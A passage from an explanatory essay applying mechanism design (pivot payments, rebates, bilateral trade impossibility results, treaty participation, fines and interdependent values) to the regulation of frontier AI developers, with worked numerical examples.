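| 6 | 33% | 16% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.8% |

Moulin notes that Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer independently discovered the same rebates using a different measure of performance. Martin Bailey's earlier proposal, from 1997, can pay out more than the mechanism collects.

Rebates work less well when there are nearly enough permits for everyone. Moulin shows that with three permits and four developers, all the value leaves the group in the worst case, whatever the rebates, unless the regulator may leave some developers with a net loss. If the regulator may do that, rebates can ensure that at most 20 percent of the value leaves.

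Returning the surplus from a common standard is harder. Cavallo proves that his approach returns nothing if developers could have any valuations, because each developer could have sent a report that left no surplus. In the three-developer example, B could have reported a gain of 20, in which case B and C together would have favored the standard. A then wouldn't have been pivotal and would have paid nothing, so B's rebate is zero.

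More elaborate rebates can do better if the regulator knows some limits on the valuations. Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues study a project with a known cost, shared equally by the participants, in *Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems*. Their model fits the security standard if the regulator knows that no developer would lose more than $30 million or gain more than $60 million. Their optimal rule for three participants then gives B a rebate of 5 and C a rebate of 15. Half of A's payment stays in the group, and the developers as a whole are exactly as well off as without the standard.

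To do better in the worst case, the rule sometimes collects money when plain pivot payments would collect none. If the standard were worth 30, 10 and −10 to the three developers, nobody would be pivotal, but the rule would still collect $8.3 million.

For three participants, the rule guarantees two-thirds of the efficient total, compared with one-third under plain pivot payments. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the total includes the cost that participants save if they don't build the project. In the example, the efficient total is 110, which is the cost of 90 plus a gain of 20. Two-thirds of that is about 73, so the guarantee alone doesn't prevent the developers from ending up worse off than if they had kept the 90.

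In October 2026, Guo proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* that the guaranteed share approaches 100 percent as the number of participants, n, grows, which settled a question open since 2012. But the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to 1/log log n, which is extremely slow. The result is of little use to a handful of frontier developers, although researchers have found the optimal rules for groups of up to five.

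### Ignoring one developer at random

The regulator can balance the budget exactly by giving up some efficiency. It picks one developer at random, ignores that developer's report and runs the pivot mechanism for the others. It then gives the ignored developer the payments it collects from them. The ignored developer can't affect the decision or the payment, so it has no reason to lie. The table shows the results for the security standard, in millions of dollars.

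| Ignored developer | Decision | Payment | A's result | B's result | C's result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reject | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Adopt | A pays B 10 | +50 | −20 | −10 | +20 |
| C | Adopt | A pays C 30 | +30 | −30 | +20 | +20 |

The developers gain $13.3 million on average, compared with a loss of $20 million when A's payment leaves the group and a total of zero under the optimal rebates. But the regulator has to accept a one-in-three chance of rejecting a standard worth adopting, and the public may object to deciding a safety rule this way.

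Nath and Sandholm (2016), in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, prove that if a strategy-proof mechanism doesn't use chance, treats all options alike and always balances its budget, it must ignore at least one participant. This holds even when valuations lie within known bounds. Choosing the ignored participant at random reduces the worst-case loss by a third for three participants and two options, and by about half for large groups. It doesn't reduce the worst-case loss when there are more options than participants.

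The draw that selects which participant to ignore must not depend on the reports. Nath and Sandholm give an example of a mechanism that ignores a participant too unimportant to affect the decision, if there is one. Another participant can gain by changing its report so that no such participant exists, because the mechanism may then select the one that changed its report and pay it the surplus.

The regulator should also make the draw after developers report. If everyone knew in advance that the regulator would ignore B, C could report a loss of 49 instead of 10 at no cost to itself. A would then pay B 49, and B could share the money with C.

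Nath and Sandholm also tested the random draw on film and joke ratings, with groups of 10 to 210 people. The average loss was 5 to almost 100 times smaller than the worst-case bound for two options. The improvement was smallest for groups of 10, and there are fewer than 10 leading AI developers.

### Selling permits and returning part of the price

Montero's auction suits a regulator that wants to limit a risky activity but doesn't know how many permits to issue. Each developer reports how many permits it would buy at every price. For each developer, the regulator uses the others' reports to calculate what each additional permit would cost everyone else, through harm to the public and fewer permits for rivals. The regulator sells the developer permits until the developer's bid for another one equals that cost. The developer pays this final price for every permit, then gets a refund that reduces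 its total payment to the total cost to others.

Suppose three identical developers each want (12 − p)/3 permits at a price of p million dollars, and x permits cause the public an expected harm of x²/2 million dollars. The regulator sells six permits at $6 million each, two to each developer. As one developer's allocation rises from zero to two, the loss to the public and the other developers rises from $4.8 million to $6 million per permit, for a total of $10.8 million. The developer pays $12 million and gets back $1.2 million, or 10 percent. If ten identical developers had the same total demand, each would get back only 2.6 percent. In either case, a developer's net payment equals the loss it causes others, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy.

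These paybacks keep developers honest but don't balance the budget. In the example, the regulator keeps $32.4 million, while the expected harm to the public is $18 million. Even after compensating the public in full, the regulator would have $14.4 million left over.

Montero shows that no refund can return the surplus exactly without losing efficiency, and he proposes an approximate one. Each developer gets the average of what the other developers would have paid if it had not taken part in the auction. In the example, this returns 28.1 of the 32.4. But for three similar developers whose demand and marginal harm are linear, the refunds can total from 60 to 150 percent of the money collected. A regulator that can't risk a deficit would have to cut the refunds by a third, and would then return between 40 and 100 percent. With ten developers, the range before any cut narrows to between 90 and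 111 percent.

The auction still works well when bidders collude. Montero proves that a cartel does best by submitting one honest bid on behalf of all its members, while the other members request no permits. If the three developers did this, the regulator would still sell six permits, but the net payment would fall from 32.4 to 18, which is just enough to compensate the public.

Like the tax scheme of Dasgupta and colleagues, the auction requires a known harm curve and developers whose valuations don't depend on what their rivals do. Developers racing each other don't meet the second condition, because the value of a permit for a large training run depends on whether competitors also have one.

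### Keeping developers uncertain about the payment rule

*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, August 2026) proposes that the designer publish several payment rules before anyone reports, each of which balances the budget. An outside event that nobody can influence then determines which rule applies, and the designer doesn't disclose the probabilities. The scheme relies on developers being pessimistic and judging it by the rule that is worst for them.

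For the security standard, two rules are enough. Under the first, A pays 40 and B and C receive 20 each. Under the second, nobody pays anything. Both rules keep all the money in the group. The first is worst for A, which therefore expects to pay 40, and the second is worst for B and C, which expect to receive nothing. These expected payments are the same as the original pivot payments, so honesty remains a dominant strategy for developers that consider only the worst case.

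Developers that assign probabilities to the rules will behave differently. Suppose B thinks each rule is equally likely. If it claims a loss of $45 million, A's payment under the first rule rises to $55 million and B's share rises from $20 million to $27.5 million, so B gains an average of $3.75 million by lying. Even a completely pessimistic B has no reason to prefer honesty, because it gets nothing under the second rule with either report. Odahara acknowledges that a lie can tie with honesty in the worst case and do better under every other rule.

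The developers' uncertainty also has to last. Odahara proves that if they share precise knowledge of how often each rule applies, the method works only for payments that already balance. Repeated use would let developers learn these frequencies, and contracts insuring them against the choice of rule would remove the uncertainty altogether.

Payments are larger when it is only partly known how often each rule applies. Suppose there are three rules, each the worst for a different developer, and an auditor certifies that each applies at least 30 percent of the time. In Odahara's construction, A would pay $160 million under its worst rule, and B and C would receive $80 million each. Under B's worst rule, B would pay $120 million on top of the $30 million the standard already costs it.

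## Getting developers to take part

Under pivot payments, the regulator adopts the security standard and B loses $30 million. B and C would both refuse to take part if they could. A voluntary scheme has to satisfy a *participation constraint*, which means each developer must be at least as well off inside the scheme as outside it. The cost of satisfying this constraint depends on what happens when a developer stays out.

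### The cost of leaving nobody worse off

Suppose there is no standard if any developer refuses to take part, so a refusal leaves everyone with zero. Under Groves payments, a developer ends up with the total gain S plus an amount h that its own report can't affect. The regulator must set h high enough that the developer would take part whatever its type. If the standard might be worth less than 40 to A, h can't be negative for A, because the regulator would reject the standard in that case and leave A with h alone. The same holds for B if it might lose more than 50, and for C if it might lose more than 30.

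Each developer must then receive at least the whole gain of $20 million. That adds up to $60 million, but the standard produces only $20 million, so someone has to put in the other $40 million. With n developers the subsidy is

(n − 1) × S.

With ten developers, it would be nine times the gain.

The regulator can pay less if it can rule out some types. If it knows that B loses at most 35, then the total gain is at least 15, given A's and C's values. It can take that 15 back from B, which cuts the subsidy to 25. If it also knows that A gains at least 50 and C loses at most 12, it needs no subsidy. It can charge A 50, pay B 35 and C 12, and have 3 left over. It doesn't need reports either, because it already knows that the standard is worth adopting.

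### Paying a developer to wait

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that when one party buys something from another, a regulator can't avoid the subsidy by accepting honesty in Bayesian equilibrium instead of as a dominant strategy.

Their theorem fits a government that wants to pay a developer to delay releasing a model, perhaps so that software companies can first fix the security holes it could exploit. The delay costs the developer c and is worth v to the government. Each knows only its own number and treats the other's as random and independent. If the ranges of possible costs and values overlap, and every number in each range is possible, no scheme can do all of the following:

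- make honesty a Bayesian equilibrium
- give each party a nonnegative expected gain, once it knows its own number
- do without outside money
- bring about the delay exactly when v exceeds c.

Suppose the developer's cost c and the government's value v are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, in billions of dollars. A developer can always claim a slightly higher cost to seek a higher price. To keep it honest, the scheme must let its expected profit grow as its cost falls, at a rate equal to the probability that the delay goes ahead. If the decision is always efficient, that probability is 1 − c, so the developer's expected profit must be at least (1 − c)²/2, which averages 1/6 over all costs. By the same reasoning, the government's expected gain must be at least v²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they must receive at least 1/3 on average, but efficient delays produce an average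 gain of only 1/6. The shortfall of 1/6, or $167 million, equals the average of the earlier (n − 1) × S.

The parties therefore have to give up some worthwhile delays. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best scheme without a subsidy produces a delay only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. A simple form of bargaining achieves this result. The government and the developer each name a price, and if the government's is higher, they agree on the midpoint. In equilibrium the developer asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the government offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If the delay costs $400 million and is worth $600 million, the developer asks for $517 million and the government offers $483 million, so they make no deal.

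These bids are best only if each party expects the other to bid this way and has the right beliefs about the other's number. With a posted price, someone announces a price of $500 million in advance, and the delay goes ahead if both parties accept. Accepting whenever the price is favorable is a dominant strategy, so neither party has to think about the other.

| Scheme | When the delay happens | Expected gain | Share of the maximum |
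|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, with a subsidy of 1/6 | v exceeds c | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best Bayesian scheme without a subsidy | v exceeds c by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Posted price of 1/2 | v is above 1/2 and c is below it | 1/8 | 75% |

In this example, most of the loss comes from making the scheme voluntary and self-financing, and requiring a dominant strategy adds about 9 percentage points. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) proves that a posted price achieves at least half of the maximum gain if both parties' numbers come from the same distribution and the price is its mean. There is no obvious reason for a government's and an AI company's numbers to come from the same distribution, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

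An intermediary that runs the scheme for profit does more harm. Myerson and Satterthwaite find that it would arrange a delay only when v exceeds c by at least 1/2, which halves the maximum gain. A treaty body funded by fees from such deals would have the same incentive to restrict them.

The theorem has exceptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller values the good at either 1 or 4 and the buyer values it at either 0 or 3. A price of 2 then brings about every worthwhile trade, but this no longer works if values in between are possible. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same whatever the decision, and show that efficient trade is possible if private information doesn't affect the parties' payoffs too strongly.

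Less private information can also help. *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) considers a buyer that knows only whether its value is above 1/3 and a seller that knows only whether its cost is below 2/3. A posted price of 1/2 then produces expected gains from trade of 4/27, or 89 percent of the maximum, which is more than any self-financing scheme achieves when both know their exact numbers. Some trades happen even though the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's value, but the gains from the additional good trades outweigh these losses. This is a reason to negotiate a delay early, before a developer has worked out exactly what it would cost, though real developers won't learn their costs in such convenient steps.

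### Why dominance leads to a posted price

Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that posted prices are essentially the only way to give both a buyer and a seller a dominant strategy when the budget must balance and trade is voluntary. If the price of a delay depended on the value the government reported, the government would sometimes understate that value to get the same delay for less. If the price depended on the developer's report, the developer would overstate its cost. Since the government pays exactly what the developer receives, there is only one price, and neither report can affect it.

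A posted price may be random, which can make it hard to recognize. In *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, Čopič and Ponsatí (2016) describe a scheme in which the parties trade at the midpoint of their reports, with a probability equal to the difference between those reports. If the delay costs 0.4 and is worth 0.8, it happens with probability 0.4 at a price of 0.6. This gives both parties the same expected payoffs as a price drawn at random between 0 and 1, although it looks like a compromise between their reports. A price drawn this way has a 40 percent chance of falling between 0.4 and 0.8, and when it does, it averages 0.6. Čopič and Ponsatí prove that every scheme meeting the three conditions is equivalent to a posted price in this way.

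*Multidimensional bargaining and posted prices* extends the result to a buyer and seller who bargain over quantities of several goods, as long as the scheme doesn't involve chance. A government that wanted a delay, access for inspectors and a share of computing power for safety research would still have to post its terms in advance.

Relaxing budget balance helps a little. In *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, Schwartz and Wen (2018) found a dominant-strategy scheme that produces larger expected gains than any posted price, but it sometimes collects more from the buyer than it pays the seller.

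### When everyone has a veto

Participation is harder to secure when there are more developers. Suppose a fund will pay up to $40 million per developer for a standard that needs everyone's consent. The standard would cost each developer either $10 million or $50 million, with equal probability and independently of the others. The average cost is $30 million, so with many developers the standard is almost certainly worth adopting.

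| Developers | Chance that the standard is worth adopting | Best chance of adopting it when it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 88% | 82% |
| 10 | 95% | 52% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | Under 2% |

The last column gives the most that any scheme can achieve if the fund has to break even on average, even if honesty only has to be a Bayesian equilibrium. With two developers, a developer that falsely claims a loss of $50 million has an even chance of blocking the standard and losing its payment. With a hundred, a false claim hardly affects the decision, so the fund has to offer low-loss developers almost $50 million as well, or they would all claim high losses. It has only $40 million for each developer.

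Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that this happens under very mild conditions. If types are independent and everyone must agree, the probability that the participants agree to an efficient proposal falls to zero as their number grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows the proposal is efficient. The few frontier developers are near the top of the table, while a treaty that needed the consent of a hundred states would be near the bottom.

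The result can reverse if participants' private information is correlated. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer 1998) studies people who must all consent to a polluting plant and who privately know how much it would harm them. The regulator pays those who report high harm only if everyone else does too. People who suffer little harm think this is unlikely, so they have little to gain by exaggerating. With many participants, the plant can operate whenever it should, if the budget only has to balance on average. AI developers' safety costs may well be correlated too, but honesty in this scheme isn't a dominant strategy because it depends on what each participant believes about the others.

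### Benefiting without joining

A developer that refuses to take part may still benefit from the others' work if they can go ahead without it. *Mechanism Design for the Environment* (Baliga and Maskin, 2003) analyzes this problem for communities that reduce pollution. The same model applies to developers that fund safety research that everyone can use.

Suppose a total of r million dollars of research is worth θ√r million dollars to a developer, and three developers have θ values of 18, 20 and 22. The efficient total is $900 million. If they share the cost in proportion to θ, they pay $270 million, $300 million and $330 million. The table compares each developer's net gain from joining with what it would get by staying out, in millions of dollars.

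| θ | Joins | Stays out, and the others carry on | Stays out, and the agreement collapses | Stays out, and the others withhold their results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 270 | 378 | 198 | 81 |
| 20 | 300 | 400 | 220 | 100 |
| 22 | 330 | 418 | 121 | 121 |

Each developer does better by staying out of the agreement if the others stay in. If the first left, the other two would want to spend $441 million between them, but the second would then gain by leaving too, and the third would spend $121 million on its own. Baliga and Maskin show that any agreement of this kind can collapse in the same way. They also show that when n communities have similar θ's, the efficient total is about n² times what they provide without an agreement.

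They conclude that a government has to compel participation when nobody can be excluded from the benefits. If it knew the θ's, it could order the developers to spend 270, 300 and 330. Otherwise it has to ask the developers for their θ's and deal with the incentive and budget problems of Groves payments, but at least no developer can refuse to take part.

A lower risk of catastrophe is a benefit of this kind, because developers share in it whether or not they take part. In a race, developers have an even stronger incentive to stay out than the table shows, because an outsider also takes customers from the developers that slow down.

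### Which threats are credible

The last two columns of the table show that joining can be attractive if staying out has consequences. One way to create those consequences is to make the agreement binding only if all three developers sign. If the terms are fixed in advance, signing is then a dominant strategy, because a developer gains by signing if both others sign and loses nothing by signing if either refuses.

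But the other developers may not stick to the clause. If the first developer refuses, the other two get $220 million and $121 million without an agreement, or $341 million in total. They would get $210 million and $231 million, or $441 million in total, if they made a new agreement between themselves. The second would need a small payment from the third to agree, but together they are $100 million better off if they ignore the clause. A developer that foresees this will refuse to sign. For this reason, Baliga and Maskin assume that such threats are empty. They also point out that offering a reluctant party better terms doesn't solve the problem, because everyone would then hold out for them.

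Threatening to withhold benefits is more credible, because carrying out the threat does the other developers little harm. It works for research they can keep to themselves, access to their computing clusters, and perhaps chips or markets that their governments control, though lost sales make those last threats more expensive. It can't work for a general reduction in risk, because they can't withhold that from a developer who refuses to take part.

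A designer can also use the outside option to raise money. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) starts from the case of Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia didn't want the missiles but feared that other countries would get them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons and received large payments from both.

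Suppose a seller has a dangerous AI system, and two states would each gain 10 by owning it but lose 30 if the other owned it. The seller tells each state that if it refuses to pay, the other will get the system. Each will pay up to 30 to prevent this, so the seller collects 60 without selling anything. A sale would bring in at most 40, the buyer's gain of 10 plus the loss of 30 it avoids. In the model of Jehiel and colleagues, a state can't escape the effects of a sale by refusing to take part, and how much it loses by refusing depends on what the seller plans to do.

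The model assumes that the seller can commit to carrying out its threats. In this example it hardly needs to, because if one state refuses, the other will gladly buy the system. The members of an AI agreement could likewise threaten to share advanced models with a non-member's closest rival. Some might be willing to do it, but sharing the models would spread the capabilities the agreement is meant to control.

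### A menu for a treaty

*A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements* (Martimort and Sand-Zantman, 2013) shows how much depends on these threats. In its model, each of many small countries chooses how much effort to put into cutting emissions. A share α of the benefit stays in that country and the rest goes to everyone. Increasing effort costs some countries less than others, and only the country itself knows its cost.

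If a treaty continues unchanged after a country refuses to join, it cannot improve on business as usual, because each country is too small to affect the total and avoids contributing by staying out. If the other countries respond to a refusal by making no effort, a fully efficient treaty is always possible, but nobody would believe such a threat. Martimort and Sand-Zantman therefore concentrate on an intermediate case, in which every country returns to business as usual after a refusal, though even this requires countries to abandon a treaty they would rather keep.

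In this case, full efficiency is possible only if enough of the benefit goes to other countries for the treaty's collapse to hurt countries. If countries' efficiency is spread evenly between 1 and 2, at least half of the benefit has to go abroad. When less than that does, the treaty has to balance two kinds of free-riding. Generous rewards for effort stop efficient countries from pretending to be inefficient, but someone has to pay for the rewards, and inefficient countries will leave if they pay too much.

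A menu of two offers can approximate the best treaty's complicated schedule of payments. A country can pay a small fee and do no more than it would have done anyway, or pay a larger fee and receive a subsidy for every unit of effort. If a country keeps 65 percent of the benefit of its own effort, the formulas give fees of 0.14 and 0.52 and a subsidy of 0.35 per unit. The least efficient 30 percent of countries choose the small fee. That fee equals what they gain from the other countries' extra effort, so they are indifferent between joining and letting the treaty collapse.

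The menu achieves 77 percent of the improvement over business as usual that full information would allow, and the best schedule achieves a little over 90 percent. Martimort and Sand-Zantman put the welfare loss from using the menu instead of the best schedule at 10.7 percent. But the welfare totals they print for this example are lower than their model gives with no treaty, so the 10.7 percent figure can't be right.

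Once the treaty is in force, each country has a dominant strategy when choosing from the menu. Its best offer doesn't depend on what the others choose, because the benefits of their efforts simply add up. The point at which countries switch from one offer to the other also stays the same if one large, reluctant country joins, which matters for AI because a few states dominate the field. But joining is not a dominant strategy, because whether a country should join depends on what it expects the others to do if it refuses.

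Countries may also join and then fail to pay. Those that choose the small fee make no extra effort, so once the others have made theirs, they gain by not paying. Martimort and Sand-Zantman find that this risk pushes the best treaty closer to business as usual. They cite the political economist Scott Barrett's observation that the Kyoto Protocol punished neither countries that stayed out nor members that broke its rules. An AI treaty could avoid part of the problem by collecting fees before anyone has to slow down.

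Even with only two countries, uncertainty about costs can rule out an efficient voluntary treaty. Slechten's *Environmental agreements under asymmetric information* shows that this happens when the range of possible costs is too wide, and examines whether it helps if an agency can certify a country's costs before talks begin. When the range is fairly narrow, one country agrees to certification and an efficient treaty becomes possible. When it is very wide, both agree to it. In between, each country would rather the other were certified, and an efficient treaty sometimes remains impossible.

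### Fines that discourage joining

Penalties for breaking an agreement also affect who joins it. A 2026 model of an AI agreement sets out the trade-off for a single developer, which can join and follow the rules, join and secretly cheat, or stay out and get zero. Let F be the fine, p the probability that inspectors catch a cheater, and m the probability that they fine an honest developer by mistake. If cheating brings a net benefit of g, the developer follows the rules when

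(p − m) × F > g.

If membership is worth V and following the rules costs C, an honest developer joins when

V − C > m × F.

The first condition sets a minimum for the fine and the second a maximum. In the model's main example, V is 0.48, C is 0.2 and g is 0.45 (for example, in billions of euros). Inspectors catch half of all cheaters and wrongly fine 6 percent of honest members. The fine must then be between 1.02 and 4.67. If inspectors caught only 10 percent of cheaters, the fine would have to exceed 11.25 to deter cheating, and no honest developer would join. Better detection and fewer wrongful fines both widen the range of workable fines, whereas a larger fine deters cheating but makes honest developers less willing to join.

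Membership is worth more when more of the industry belongs. In the example, the agreement covers 60 percent of frontier capacity, and the value of membership, V, is 0.8 times that share. If coverage fell below about 33 percent, no fine could deter cheating without keeping honest developers out. A developer that expects few others to join will therefore stay out, so joining is not a dominant strategy, and everyone staying out is an equilibrium.

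A minimum-membership clause could fix this by having the agreement take effect only once its members had enough capacity to make joining worthwhile. Signing would then never leave an honest developer worse off than staying out, assuming outsiders get a payoff of zero. If outsiders also benefit from members' safety efforts, a developer may still prefer to wait until enough others have signed.

### Compelling companies and persuading states

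A national government can avoid most of these problems by making the scheme compulsory. B then has to accept its $30 million loss from the security standard, and the regulator can use pivot payments without a subsidy. A company can still move abroad or withdraw a product, so compulsion works best when the rules apply to everyone who sells in the country, wherever they are based. Companies will accept a greater burden to stay in a larger market.

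The law can also help without compelling anyone, by changing what developers have before they negotiate. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that one party starts with all of what is for sale, as when a developer has an unrestricted right to release its model. Schottmüller notes that their impossibility result can fail when the parties start with more equal shares, as the economists Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987. A party that may end up either buying or selling has less reason to overstate or understate what a share is worth to it. A legislature could create this starting point by dividing release rights among developers, but honesty would be a Bayesian equilibrium and not a dominant strategy.

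States mostly can't compel each other, so a treaty has to leave each one better off than it would be outside, both when it signs and later, when it could withdraw. But each state can compel its own companies, so a treaty can cover many developers with the consent of only a few governments, which makes the problem of many vetoes less severe.

If only two states matter and one would pay the other to slow down, they are in the position of the buyer and the seller. If neither can bring in outside money and both want a scheme in which honesty is a dominant strategy, someone must fix the terms in advance, and each state can only accept or refuse them. Even this option assumes that each state knows what the terms are worth to it without having to learn what the other knows about the risks.

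## When beliefs about risk are private

The payment schemes described so far rely on each developer knowing what a decision is worth to it. A developer may not know this when the decision depends on how dangerous a technology is. If one developer puts the chance of a disaster at 3 percent and its rival puts it at 12 percent, the regulator needs to know why they disagree. The developers may have weighed the same evidence differently, or one may have evidence that the other lacks.

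### Different readings of the same evidence

Suppose a pause would cost each of two developers $70 million in lost sales but prevent a possible disaster that would cost each of them $1 billion. Both have read the same research, and neither would change its mind after hearing the other's opinion. Developer A puts the chance of the disaster at 3 percent, so it values the pause at $30 million − $70 million = −$40 million. Developer B puts the chance at 12 percent, so it values the pause at $120 million − $70 million = $50 million.

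The regulator can treat these beliefs like preferences. The reported values add up to 10, so the regulator adopts the pause, and B makes a pivot payment of 40. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy because the pause's value to each developer doesn't depend on what the other believes.

Whether the pause is efficient depends on whose beliefs count. If the regulator puts the chance at 6 percent, it thinks the pause is worth −10 to each developer and wastes $20 million. It might ask developers only about their costs and use its own estimate of the risk. But under Groves payments, a developer does best when the regulator's estimate of the developer's value matches the developer's own. So A would report a cost of 100 instead of 70, and B would report 10. The regulator would again calculate values of −40 and 50 and adopt the pause.

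The regulator can still estimate harm to the public using its own beliefs, which developers' reports don't affect. But it has to accept the developers' beliefs about their own losses, and this favors optimists. If two developers differ only in how dangerous they think a large training run is, an auction gives the permit to the less worried one, even if that developer is wrong.

### Evidence that a rival lacks

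If A would change its estimate after seeing B's test results, the two developers have *interdependent values*, meaning that what one knows affects what the decision is worth to the other. *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers* (Feng, Niemeyer and Wu, 2023) uses a simple example of this kind that fits a decision on whether to allow a new training method.

Each developer has tested the method on its own systems and summarized the result as a number, a for Developer A and b for Developer B. A high number means that the method looks safe and profitable. Because their systems differ, each developer's own result counts in full and its rival's counts by half:

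value to A = a + b/2

value to B = b + a/2.

Suppose a is 50 and b is −60, in millions of dollars. The method is then worth 20 to A and −35 to B, so the regulator should reject it. A's Groves payment depends on what the decision is worth to B, and the regulator now has to use A's report to estimate that value. The table shows what happens if B is honest.

| A's report | Estimated value to A | Estimated value to B | Decision | A's payment | A's true net result |
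|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (honest) | 20 | −35 | Reject | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 70 | −10 | Adopt | 10 | +10 |

A makes the method look safer, which gets it adopted and cuts the charge for B's loss from 35 to 10. A could not do this with private values, because the regulator would learn B's loss only from B.

Other payments can't fix the problem in general. Williams and Radner (1988), in *Informational Externalities and the Scope of Efficient Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, showed that when values are interdependent, no efficient mechanism, in general, makes honesty a dominant strategy. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) explains why this is so in auctions, where one bidder's false report could make the auctioneer overcharge another.

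### Honesty when the others are honest

The strongest remaining goal is an *ex post equilibrium*, in which honest reporting is best for each developer whatever the others' types are, as long as the others also report honestly. A developer then needs no beliefs about what its rivals know, but it must trust their reports. With private values, ex post equilibrium is the same as strategy-proofness.

Feng and colleagues give payments that achieve it in the example. If the regulator adopts the method, each developer receives half of the other's reported result, or pays that amount if the result is negative. A's payoff from adoption is a + b/2 + b/2 = a + b, and B's is the same. The method's total value is 1.5(a + b), which is positive exactly when a + b is positive, so both developers want the regulator to adopt it exactly when that is efficient. With results of 50 and −60, adoption would leave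 each developer with −10, so neither has a reason to lie.

Now suppose B's true result is −60 but it reports −48. If A honestly reports 50, the regulator adopts the method and A pays 24 for something worth 20. A would do better to report 40, which would make the regulator reject the method. B gains nothing from this lie, but it might misreport by mistake or because hackers altered its results. Honesty is a dominant strategy for A only if it is A's best choice even then.

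The payments don't balance either, because the regulator has to contribute half of a + b whenever it adopts the method. Honesty also may not be the only equilibrium. Generalizations of the Vickrey auction for interdependent values can have many equilibria, including inefficient ones (Chung and Ely 2019, *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*).

Payments of this kind work only if evidence that makes a decision more attractive to a developer also makes it better for the group. Economists call this a *single-crossing* condition. Jehiel and Moldovanu's *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2001) states a version for developers whose private information is a single number. If an increase in that number raises a developer's own value more under one option than another, it must also raise the total value more under that option. In the example, each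 additional million in A's result adds $1 million to A's value and $1.5 million to the total, so the condition holds.

In a race, payments may not be able to make a developer adopt a method only when it is worth adopting overall. Suppose A's tests show how powerful the method would make A's models, and each million that A gains costs B two million in lost business. The method is then worth adopting only if A's result is low. But A would pay at least as much to adopt the method after a high result as after a low one, so no payments can lead A to adopt it after a low result and reject it after a high one.

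Cohen, Feldman and colleagues (2022), in *Interdependent Public Projects*, ask how much value a regulator can still guarantee a group when single-crossing fails. A deterministic mechanism can't guarantee any share of the maximum, even if honesty only has to be an ex post equilibrium. A mechanism that chooses at random among honest rules of this kind may do no better than picking a project at random. This remains true even when each developer's evidence matters less the stronger the others' evidence is, a condition that helps in auctions. But under similar conditions, a mechanism that can exclude some participants from using a project can guarantee a quarter of the maximum. That result could apply to a shared testing laboratory, which can turn developers away, but not to a general reduction in risk, which benefits every developer.

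### Evidence with several parts

A single number can rarely summarize a developer's evidence about risk. Suppose A knows its own gain from the method, g, and has also discovered that the method would expose B's systems to attack, causing B a loss of z. If B has no other interest in the method, the regulator should adopt it when g exceeds z.

Whatever B reports, A can only use its own report to choose between adoption at one price and rejection at another. A prefers adoption when g exceeds the difference between the two prices. Since z doesn't affect A's payoff, it can't affect this choice, so the regulator can't make the decision depend on z. If the regulator knew g, it could remove A's reason to hide the danger by setting a price that left A indifferent, but g is private too.

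Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that no efficient mechanism exists in such cases, even if honesty only has to be a Bayesian equilibrium. They then show that the problem usually remains when A's evidence affects its own payoff too. Suppose developers are choosing between two training methods, and A's evidence shows that the first is worth x to A and the second is worth y. Developer B would also gain x from the first method, but y doesn't affect B. A will choose the first method when x − y exceeds some price, whereas the difference in total value depends on 2x − y. If B's own evidence favors the second method by 15, the regulator should choose the first when 2x − y exceeds 15. It should therefore choose the first method if x = y = 20 but not if x = y = 10, although A's preference between the methods is the same in both cases.

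An efficient mechanism can exist only if each participant's evidence about the methods affects that participant and the group in the same proportions. This is true when values are private or when the evidence matters equally to everyone, but otherwise only by coincidence. In one of Jehiel and Moldovanu's examples, full efficiency is impossible if one participant's value depends even slightly on another's evidence.

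These results assume that developers' evidence is statistically independent. Results from tests of the same danger will probably be correlated, and Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that correlation makes some efficient mechanisms possible. They add that the known mechanisms that rely on it are unintuitive and may need unlimited payments.

A weak dependence may also do little damage. In *A Dynamic Non-direct Implementation Mechanism for Interdependent Value Problems*, McLean and Postlewaite recall their earlier result that small changes to Groves-type payments restore incentives for honesty when participants are "informationally small", meaning roughly that each one's information adds little to what the others know. This may be true of a developer using well-known methods, but not of one that has just trained the world's most capable model and is the only one to have tested it.

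### Giving up efficiency does not help much

A regulator that gives up on efficiency usually still can't find a workable rule that responds to evidence. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, study the case where developers' evidence has several continuous dimensions, their values are interdependent and payments are allowed. They prove that, apart from special cases, the only deterministic rules that make honesty an ex post equilibrium choose the same option whatever the evidence. Even letting one developer decide doesn't work, because that developer would sometimes change its choice after learning what the others know.

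One exception that may be useful arises when B's evidence only adds an amount to A's value or subtracts one, as in the a + b/2 example. The regulator can then cancel that amount with a payment. This makes values effectively private, so developers could, for instance, vote on the method under a rule that requires unanimity. The other main exception is private goods, where each participant cares only about what it receives itself. Bikhchandani showed that rules that respond to evidence are possible in that case. Permits for training runs don't qualify in a race, because developers care who else gets one.

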